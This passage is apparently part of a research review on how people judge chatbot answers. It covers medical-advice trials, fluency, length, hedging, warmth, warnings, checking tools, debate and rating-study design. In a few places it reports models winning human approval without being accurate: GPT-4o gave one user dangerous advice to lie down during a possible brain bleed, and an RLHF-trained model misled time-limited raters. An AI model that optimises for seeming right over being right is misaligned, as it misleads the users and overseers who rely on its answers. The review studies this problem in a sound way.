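Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. Across the whole trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. In at least three out of ten conversations, the chatbot named a relevant condition but the participant finished without naming one, which is a failure to use a right answer rather than trust in a wrong one.

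Participants were also poor at telling the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions participants listed at the end were correct 39% of the time, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

The models also gave some dangerous advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, although only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. When asked to justify a decision, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

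The survey at the end showed most clearly that people's approval of the chatbots did not match their results. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better on one task and worse on the other. Users of Llama 3 and Command R+ were no more likely than the control group to say this.

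The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) blames the models' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information". The trial only partly supports this, since the same models did far better when they received the full description of the illness.

All three models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. Technology companies have since begun to release services designed for health advice, according to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). These services may well be better at asking patients for relevant details, but exam scores would not measure that. In several cases in the trial, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, but people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

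### Why the studies disagree

Only two of these studies asked the public to judge AI answers that someone had already sorted by accuracy, and they disagree sharply.

| | Accurate AI answers accepted | Less accurate AI answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues, source hidden | 95% | 87% | 8 points |
| Shekar and colleagues, labelled as AI | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| Denecke and Gabarron, labelled as AI | 75.2% | 22.6% | 53 points |

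People who knew they were reading AI answers accepted nearly all of them in one study and rejected most of the inaccurate ones in the other, so knowing the source can't be the main reason the results differ. Knowing or guessing the source matters more in comparisons with doctors, where it can change the result.

The wording of the question probably explains a little of the difference. Shekar and colleagues asked whether an answer was "valid", yes or no, and a reader might call an answer valid just because it addresses the question. Denecke and Gabarron asked whether the advice was accurate and let people say they were undecided. Counting the undecided participants as approving would raise Denecke and Gabarron's figures to 86% and 42%, still a difference of 44 points.

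The errors themselves probably explain most of the rest. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write inaccurate replies on request, and deliberate errors are likely to be fairly obvious. GPT-3's errors were unintended and looked like ordinary answers, which made them harder to see. Some may not have been errors, because doctors who knew the answers came from GPT-3 put even debatable ones in the low-accuracy group. Chatbots in everyday use also make unintended errors, so their mistakes are probably closer to GPT-3's, though more than a third of readers missed even a blunter error like the one about headaches.

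Which kind of error is more common matters a lot to a developer who trains a model on approval. If readers behaved as they did with Denecke and Gabarron's replies, making ten more answers in every hundred accurate would raise approval by about five points. At the rates Shekar and colleagues found, the same improvement would raise it by less than one point.

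## Which features of an answer make people believe it?

Longer explanations, confident wording and a chatty manner all make people more inclined to believe an AI answer, according to experiments that varied these features. Fluent writing probably does too, but the classic evidence comes from single sentences, so it is less clear how far the effect extends to whole answers.

To learn which features of an answer make people believe it, researchers have to change one feature, keep the rest of the answer the same, and compare how people react to each version. Comparisons between ChatGPT and doctors or lawyers can't isolate a single feature, because their answers differ in length, tone, layout and content all at once.

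A feature that mainly raises belief in wrong answers makes readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it raises belief in both equally, approval goes up but readers can still tell them apart as well as before.

### Fluent writing

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), the classic study of processing fluency, or ease of reading, found that people judged statements true more often when they were easier to read. Participants saw statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background.

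The usual explanation is that readers notice that a statement is easy to take in but not why. Familiar statements are also easy to take in, so readers mistake the ease for familiarity and the familiarity for truth. Repeating a statement has a similar effect. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, lists this "truth effect" among the human weaknesses that help make language models' false statements convincing.

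Later work showed that people's tendency to believe statements that are easy to read depends on experience. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Christian Unkelbach trained people on statements in which ease of reading was linked to falsehood. Afterwards, they took ease of reading as a sign that a statement was false. Chatbot users could in principle learn to distrust smooth prose in the same way. But Unkelbach's participants learned from feedback on which statements were true, and someone who asks a chatbot for medical or legal advice rarely gets such feedback.

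Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct fact.

These experiments used short, isolated statements, which give readers little to judge by except how easy they are to read. A chatbot's answer also contains reasons, examples and sometimes sources. Well-written answers can also be hard to read. People preferred GPT-4o's legal advice to the lawyers' even though it was harder to read, so ease of reading can't explain that preference.

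*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) provides some observational evidence about whole answers. People evaluated answers from several language models in three rounds and often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass.

This fits the theory, but the researchers did not vary how fluent the answers were, so they can't show that fluency caused the mistakes. They also changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds. Either change, or tiredness, could have pushed the evaluators towards surface cues.

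### Longer explanations

The evidence on length is more direct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how confident a model was in its answers with how confident people were after reading its explanations. They measured the two separately:

1. They put a question to the model and recorded the probability it assigned to its answer. For multiple-choice questions, this came from the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability of "true".
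2. They then had the model write an explanation of the answer it had already given.
3. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

In the researchers' made-up illustration, the model gives its answer a 46% chance of being right and the reader gives it 95%.

Steyvers and colleagues looked at two gaps. The *calibration gap* concerns how well stated confidence matches accuracy. People who say they are 80% confident in a group of answers are badly calibrated if only 55% of those answers are right. The *discrimination gap* concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who states 55% confidence in every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which answers are right.

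In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities were a better guide to accuracy, so they contained useful information that readers did not get from the text.

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50–63% of the final sets right. Participants used to more accurate chatbots would have guessed too high even if they had read the explanations carefully. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are also well behind current ones, though the finding is mainly about how people read.

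In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of confidence in the wording. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right. The extra length was not evidence of accuracy, because the model had generated its answer before it wrote any of the versions.

Participants may have been persuaded by the extra reasons that a longer explanation usually contains, so this result doesn't show that word count alone impresses people. Trusting an answer more because it gives more reasons would make sense with a human expert, who might struggle to write three paragraphs in support of a guess, but a language model can easily do so for a wrong answer. The multiple-choice questions were hard enough that people without training in the subject do little better than chance, so most participants had no good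 way to check the reasons.

Users can change the length of an answer without meaning to. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer 50 harmless medical questions. The answers averaged 188 words when the asker gave no introduction, and 259 to 268 words when the asker claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. The researchers did not measure whether the longer answers were better. If the longer answers were no better, people who mention who they are may be more convinced for no good reason.

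### Confident wording

Readers do pay attention to how sure an answer sounds. When Steyvers and colleagues opened the explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence, people's own confidence in the answers changed with it. That is causal evidence, and reacting this way is sensible if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. (Matching the wording to the model's own confidence did narrow both gaps.)

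However, models' ordinary wording reflects it only weakly. In the main part of their study, Sadi and colleagues asked the five models 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one missing a key piece of information. They recorded whether each answer contained a *hedge*, such as "I think" or "might".

| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| Right answers | 11.1% | 88.9% |

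About 75% of wrong answers and 89% of right answers carried no hedge, so right and wrong answers mostly sounded alike. If someone were given one of each at random and guessed from the wording which was wrong, they would succeed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

About 44% of all the answers were wrong. A hedge was a useful warning, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but only about one answer in six had one. Among unhedged answers, 40% were wrong, so a reader who saw no hedge could lower the estimated chance of an error by only four percentage points. If the models had hedged 90% of their wrong answers and no more of their right ones than they did, only about 8% of the unhedged answers would have been wrong.

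The models rarely used emphatic language, and only 2% of wrong answers contained words such as "definitely". They mostly stated things plainly, as people normally do with facts they know, so readers who take plain wording as a sign of knowledge are relying on a feature that nearly every answer has. The comparison of ChatGPT with Stack Overflow found much the same pattern.

The problem was clearest with incomplete questions. For example, a question asking which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models correctly asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they mostly guessed which person or thing the question was about, and 52% of these answers were wrong. But they hedged only 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, not significantly more than the 22% for complete ones. They stated their assumption or pointed out that something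 was missing in just 27 of 471 answers.

The 75% figure probably overstates how confident the wrong answers sounded. Sadi and colleagues did not count weaker qualifications such as "likely" as hedges. They also instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt. The two people who coded the wording agreed only moderately at first, but fully after they reread the definitions and scored it again. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, and the study included none of the leading commercial models.

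The study also measured only what the models wrote, not what anyone believed. Together with the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, it suggests that readers respond to a signal that carries little information. However, neither study used the same answers to test both whether readers respond to the signal and how informative it is.

When a model does hedge, readers disagree about what the hedge means. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers of seven languages read answers with different expressions of confidence. For each answer, the readers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to place on being right. In English, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide. Some readers' ranges for the same expression did not overlap.

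Readers also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to expressions of low confidence, and Japanese speakers gave lower ones to expressions of high confidence. An AI model wrote the expressions separately in each language, so some of this difference may come from the wording rather than the readers. Disagreement within a language is probably larger than the results show, because the researchers excluded people whose readings of the clearest expressions were too far from what the researchers expected. The figures are rough because each language had only seven to ten readers.

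People may also miss hedges, as they seemed to in the medical study with the heartburn and headache replies. Steyvers and colleagues may have found a clearer effect because they put the expression of confidence at the start of the explanation, where it is hard to overlook.

### A conversational manner

A chattier chatbot makes people more likely to find even plainly false claims credible. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar (2026) tested this in an experiment published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a sample question and got an answer containing false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective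 than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

People who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible than people who got the plain one. Most of the conversational group may still not have believed the claim about ginger.

Liao and Sundar attribute the result to what they call the *negative machine heuristic*, the tendency to think that machines lack human intuition and can't make subjective judgments. A chatbot that talks like a person seems less like a machine, so people are less inclined to judge it that way. This is a slightly odd explanation for belief in a medical claim, because whether ginger cures cancer isn't a matter of intuition. Perhaps people are also wary of machines on factual questions, and a conversational style reduces that wariness too. Sundar also suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's question, which might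 make it more convincing even to someone with no opinion about machines.

The evidence that a chatbot's style affects belief is stronger than the evidence for either explanation of why. The researchers could vary how the chatbot talked, but they couldn't directly vary how people felt about machines. Those feelings changed with the style, which fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't show that the feelings caused the belief.

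The chatbot gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether a chatty manner makes people worse at telling true from false. It might raise belief in true answers just as much. An earlier study by Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, compared conversational answers with static text like that on Wikipedia. According to a summary by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, the conversational form made information seem more credible and made people worse at detecting inaccuracies.

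Yazan and colleagues then tested a narrower feature, warmth. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers rewritten to sound warm, with emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to say more at the end.

The questions had tempting wrong answers. One was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot sometimes answered with the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a group of species rather than a single animal. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and they earned a little extra for right answers.

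When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues call this effect indirect and suggest that it came from increased uncertainty. They also found that whether people checked an answer depended mainly on personal factors, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and not on features of the answer.

The two chatbots differed only modestly in warmth. People rated the warm one 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.78, which is above the middle of the scale. A colder chatbot might have produced a bigger difference. The added greeting and sign-off also made the warm answers longer, so length could explain a little of the effect.

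Friendliness doesn't always make errors harder to catch. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot and found that politeness made them less susceptible to its false answers. This may not conflict with evidence that friendliness can hide errors, because politeness, warmth and chattiness overlap in everyday speech, but a chatbot can be polite without emojis or small talk. Yazan and colleagues describe earlier findings on warmth as mixed. In one study, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more although its guidance was worse. In another, warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot.

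## Do expertise, warnings, hedges or checking tools help users spot errors?

Warnings, hedges and checking tools can all help users spot errors, but the gains are often small, and some depend on conditions that everyday use doesn't meet. Expertise probably helps too, if users have enough of it.

A remedy can make people believe fewer wrong answers just by making them believe fewer answers overall. Suppose readers accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a warning lowers those figures to 60% and 40%. The readers are more suspicious, but they are no better at telling right from wrong, because the gap between the two figures is still 20 points. Their discernment improves only if the gap widens.

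Little of the evidence on expertise measures this gap. A doctor with a year's experience caught many of ChatGPT's errors about drugs, but programmers who knew a topic were not significantly better at catching errors about it. Experts can also distrust AI answers without being good at telling which ones are wrong. Some doctors, for example, gave answers lower marks when they knew that GPT-3 had written them.

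### Warnings

A general warning can improve discernment slightly. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: one true, one slightly false and one very false. For example, one true answer gave a colour as white, while the slightly false version gave it as pale violet and the very false version as neon green. Each of the 419 participants rated 18 answers, six of each kind. About half saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

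| Average accuracy rating (out of 5) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Very false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of false answer and left the true ones alone, so it did more than add suspicion. But the effect was small. The share of slightly false answers that people marked as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%, and the share of very false ones from 48% to 57%. (The researchers counted "unsure" as a miss.)

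The same warning appeared with every answer, so participants couldn't use it to identify the wrong ones. At most, it could prompt them to use what they already knew. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the warning may have worked because their participants were relatively educated and used to technology, and that it would be less effective for people with less knowledge.

Participants could also click buttons to like, dislike or share an answer. They liked 71% of the true answers, 52% of the slightly false ones and 34% of the very false ones. The warning made participants dislike false answers more often but had no significant effect on likes or shares. A company that counted only likes would therefore have seen almost no sign that its users were more discerning.

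Two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were false, and participants spent only about 15 minutes on it. ChatGPT already carried a similar notice in 2023, and people who have seen such a notice hundreds of times above mostly correct answers may well have stopped reading it.

### Hedges

Unlike a general warning, a hedge can mark a particular answer as uncertain. People respond strongly to hedges when they have little other information. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's".

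In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on longer answers. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and gave most of them answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four and wrong on four. For some participants, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

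| Agreed with the AI | When it was right | When it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92% | 56% | 36 points |
| First-person group, hedge | 89% | 48% | 41 points |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 95% | 67% | 28 points |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83% | 52% | 31 points |

Even random hedges seem to have widened the gap a little, probably because participants could look things up and the hedges prompted them to do so. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A search can confirm a right answer or expose a wrong one, so it can improve discernment even when the hedge that prompted it was random.

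The evidence that hedges help users spot errors is mixed. People who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, significantly more than the 64% for people who saw no hedges. But within each group, people were not significantly more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. People who had no AI did as well as any group, at 74%, partly because the AI was wrong half the time.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. People who saw them rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. This gives a developer who cares about usage some reason to leave hedges out, even if the hedges help users.

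### Hedging only where the model is wrong

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of informative hedges. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI picks one from 24 similar pieces and places it. The person normally can't see which piece the AI chose. They showed recorded moves to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each one. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

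Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, plus hedges when the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

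In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of those wrong moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedges, while acceptance of right moves barely changed. A real product couldn't place hedges this way because it wouldn't have the correct answers.

A real product could use the fourth version. The researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when it spread the probability over many pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell only from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance. Overall, people told right moves from wrong ones no better than with the description alone, and possibly worse.

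A little arithmetic shows why it matters so much where the hedges go. If a hedge lowers acceptance by the same amount wherever it appears, then

change in the gap = drop caused by a hedge × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

If each hedged answer brings a drop of 25 points, hedging every wrong answer and no right ones would widen the gap by 25 points. Hedging both equally often would leave the gap unchanged, however sensible the hedges sounded. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that a model that hedged whenever its uncertainty was higher than usual would flag 57–68% of its wrong moves, but also 41–48% of its right ones. That would widen the gap by two to seven points. At the rates at which Sadi and colleagues' five models hedged, it would widen by about three points.

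The hedges from the model in the human study were a particularly poor guide to its mistakes. About 64% of the moves shown were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong moves about 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's hedges. Newer models were not much better on the full set of moves. Given one wrong move and one right one, the three models tested, including GPT-5.5, were less confident in the wrong one only 55–66% of the time.

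One cause of this is that a model can be confident even when it is confused. When the researchers filled the board with pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty hardly changed. A model often chose one wrong piece with about as much confidence as it would have had in the right one, rather than dividing its confidence among the similar pieces. A hedge based on the model's uncertainty will miss that kind of error.

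Participants in this experiment could not check a hedged answer, whereas those in the medical experiment could search the web. This probably explains why the model's own hedges did not help here, while random hedges helped somewhat in the medical experiment. A hedge can help users either by marking answers that are more likely to be wrong or by prompting them to check, if they have a way to do so.

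The precise description did not depend on the model's ability to assess its own accuracy. It cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Showing people the board cut acceptance of wrong moves even more, but they also rejected more right moves.

### Checking tools

Checking tools help the people who use them, but many people don't. *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar's experiment with the chatty health assistant, also compared ways of helping people spot its false answers. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group could press a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to press it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button.

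The icon alone did not lower trust. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of participants checked when they had the option. People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so comparing them with the others may overstate the button's effect. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but real users might find it tiresome to click for every answer.

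Because all the assistant's answers were false, the experiment can't show how checking affects belief in right answers. A reliable checker should raise that belief, or at least not lower it. An unreliable one could raise or lower it, and most users would find its verdict as hard to assess as the original answer. The check also has to be demanding, unlike the few simple tests that students ran on AI-written programs.

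People may also lose the benefit of a checking tool once they stop using it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month classifying news items as real or fake and discussing their verdicts with an AI. They did 21% better on average during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week they were doing 15% worse on new items without help. The study is small, and a different form of practice with an AI that explains its reasoning might work better, but these results show no sign that people learned to spot errors for themselves.

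### Does the user's own doubt help?

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people who doubt their own knowledge rarely say so when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could consult an AI that was almost always wrong.

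In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time with it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Some people who followed the AI would have answered correctly on their own, so it did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

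Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. This raised the accuracy of people who had the AI's help from 7–11% to 14–17%. It also made them decline more often in two of the three experiments, though still only 7–8% of the time. When they could choose whether to see the AI's advice, participants with the incentive asked for it somewhat less often.

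Those incentives should have made declining very attractive, since answering earns money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, people with the AI got 16% right and declined 8%, so they got about 76% wrong, for an average loss of six cents per question. People without the AI lost about half a cent per question. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test warnings, so we don't know whether telling people the AI was unreliable would have worked better than paying them.

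The AI advice in this study was wrong almost every time, which is very unusual. The researchers asked about obscure visual details because language models learn mostly from text, and they used a model that was easy to build into the survey, not a leading one. When they tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show how AI affects accuracy in general, because anyone who follows advice that is almost always wrong will do badly.

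The researchers argue that people's reluctance to say "I don't know" can't be explained as sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. If chatbots had usually been right in their experience, it was reasonable to expect the same here. The experiments show that people couldn't tell from the answers that something was wrong. But they can't show whether money makes people better at telling good advice from bad, because there was almost no good advice for the more careful participants to reject by mistake.

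### Hearing both sides

A debate gives the user an opponent's criticism of each answer. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge picks one. Researchers are mostly interested in debate as a way to train models. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weak judge produce better labels for a stronger model's answers. Debate is also a good test of discernment, because one of the two answers is right and distrusting both doesn't help the judge choose it.

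Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read and the judges couldn't. The models could quote from the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified. Some judges saw models debate the answer, while others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% with a debate.

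The researchers also made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and choosing the one most likely to persuade the judge. This made verdicts less accurate when the judge heard from a single adviser, but more accurate in a debate, because arguments for the right answer improved more than arguments for the wrong one. The judges in this part were AI models, so the results may not hold for people. If they do, selecting arguments for approval is much less harmful when someone is arguing the other side.

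The verified quotations probably helped the judges a lot. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a model defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to know. The researchers had also trained their human judges and kept only 21 of the original 30 afterward.

In a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no hidden text to quote from and found a much weaker result. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for roughly half of the human judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate significantly raised the judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no real difference (51% before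 and 49% after).

The percentages for the debate match a rise from 38 to 53 correct judges out of 92, and 53 is not reliably better than chance in a group that size. The debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the judges were still far less accurate than those who could rely on verified quotations.

Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight given to confident judges, worked somewhat better and raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Debate did not consistently help AI judges. When they had no planted beliefs, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

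## How can a study separate perceived quality from verified quality?

A study can separate perceived quality from verified quality by checking each answer against a standard that the raters can't see, and by changing whether an answer is right without changing how it reads. Most comparisons of AI and human answers do only the first, or neither. The answers usually differ in length and tone as well as in correctness, as with ChatGPT and Stack Overflow, so any of these features may explain why readers prefer one source over the other. Collecting more ratings of the same answers doesn't help, because the features still vary together.

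### Varying truth and style separately

A *crossed design* covers every combination of the features in question. Researchers might write four versions of the answer to each question and have people rate them. These mean ratings out of 5 are invented:

| | Right | Wrong | Effect of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Curt | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Effect of fluency | 0.5 | 0.9 | |

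These readers prefer correct answers in both styles. But fluency affects their ratings more than correctness does (0.7 points on average, compared with 0.4), and errors lower the ratings of fluent answers less than those of curt ones.

Suppose a researcher compares only a chatbot's fluent wrong answers with an expert's curt right ones, and the wrong answers score 0.3 points higher. They lost 0.2 points for being wrong but gained 0.5 for being fluent, so readers seem to prefer errors even though they penalized them. If the chatbot had been right and the expert wrong, the right answers would have scored 1.1 points higher, and the same readers would have seemed excellent at judging accuracy.

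In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) ran an experiment that varied errors and length independently. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words and in about 50, sometimes correctly and sometimes with deliberate errors, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. Judges then chose between pairs of answers. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time (counting a tie as half a win).

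| Elo rating | Online workers | Judges with a master's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Short, several major errors | 937 | 832 |

The online workers rated long answers with major errors, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress, above short correct ones. The gap corresponds to the long answers winning about 58% of the time. When the answers were equally long, the workers rated the correct ones higher.

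The ratings are noisy. Online workers also rated short answers with one minor error above short correct ones (1002 to 970). The 33-point advantage of short correct answers over short answers with major errors could therefore easily be chance. The more educated judges clearly preferred short correct answers to long ones with major errors, but they saw only 200 of the 5,280 pairs.

Length is not only a matter of style, since another 50 words can hold more advice. Rewriting an answer to make it more fluent can also change what it claims. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models distort the certainty of a claim when they reword it. If the fluent versions in a crossed design also sound more certain, the researchers have varied both fluency and certainty.

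A simpler design changes a single fact in an answer, as in the experiment in which a colour was white, pale violet or neon green. If everything else stays the same, any systematic difference in the ratings must come from that fact. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent set up to produce correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code with a defect that made the supplied checks fail. Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

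A study that plants errors can't measure how often people miss the errors that models make on their own, because the result depends on which errors the researchers plant. In one such study, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the planted errors, depending on the task.

Researchers who have only existing answers can adjust for style statistically, as some chatbot rankings do, by estimating how much features such as length and formatting raise ratings and subtracting that amount. This works only for features they have measured, and only if the data include enough combinations of style and correctness. If every long answer is wrong and every short one is right, no calculation can separate the effects of length and correctness. Subtracting the same amount from every answer can also be misleading. In the invented example, subtracting the average effect of fluency (0.7 points) would take too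 much from the right answers and too little from the wrong ones.

### What raters know and what they stand to gain

In their experiments on RLHF, Wen and colleagues had three to five people with no time limit produce the answer key for questions about long texts, while raters had three minutes. Raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. The researchers compared false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, the trained model might have seemed more misleading just because it failed on questions where errors were harder to spot.

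Limiting raters' time or information lets researchers study people who can't fully check an answer, even when the raters are as skilled as the people who set the standard. But the limit itself affects the result. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people judged 72.7% of news headlines correctly without time pressure and 69.6% with it. Ordinary users choose how long to spend on an answer, so a study with a three-minute limit may overstate or understate how gullible they are.

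A study can measure how much knowing the source affects ratings by showing the source to some raters and hiding it from others. *LLM or Human?* (2026) did this with summaries of research papers, telling one group how far a language model had been involved and asking the other group to guess. Hiding the source doesn't work if raters recognise it from the style, as the programmers usually did with ChatGPT, but asking them to guess at least shows whether they recognised it.

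Paying raters for correct judgments gives them a reason to look for errors instead of choosing the answer they enjoyed reading. But payment schemes can have odd effects. For programs, Wen and colleagues paid as follows:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A rater who couldn't tell whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, but only $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. A study of calibration needs a *proper scoring rule*, under which people do best on average by stating what they believe. One such rule deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Under this rule, someone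 who is 50% sure loses 0.25 by saying so and an average of 0.5 by claiming certainty.

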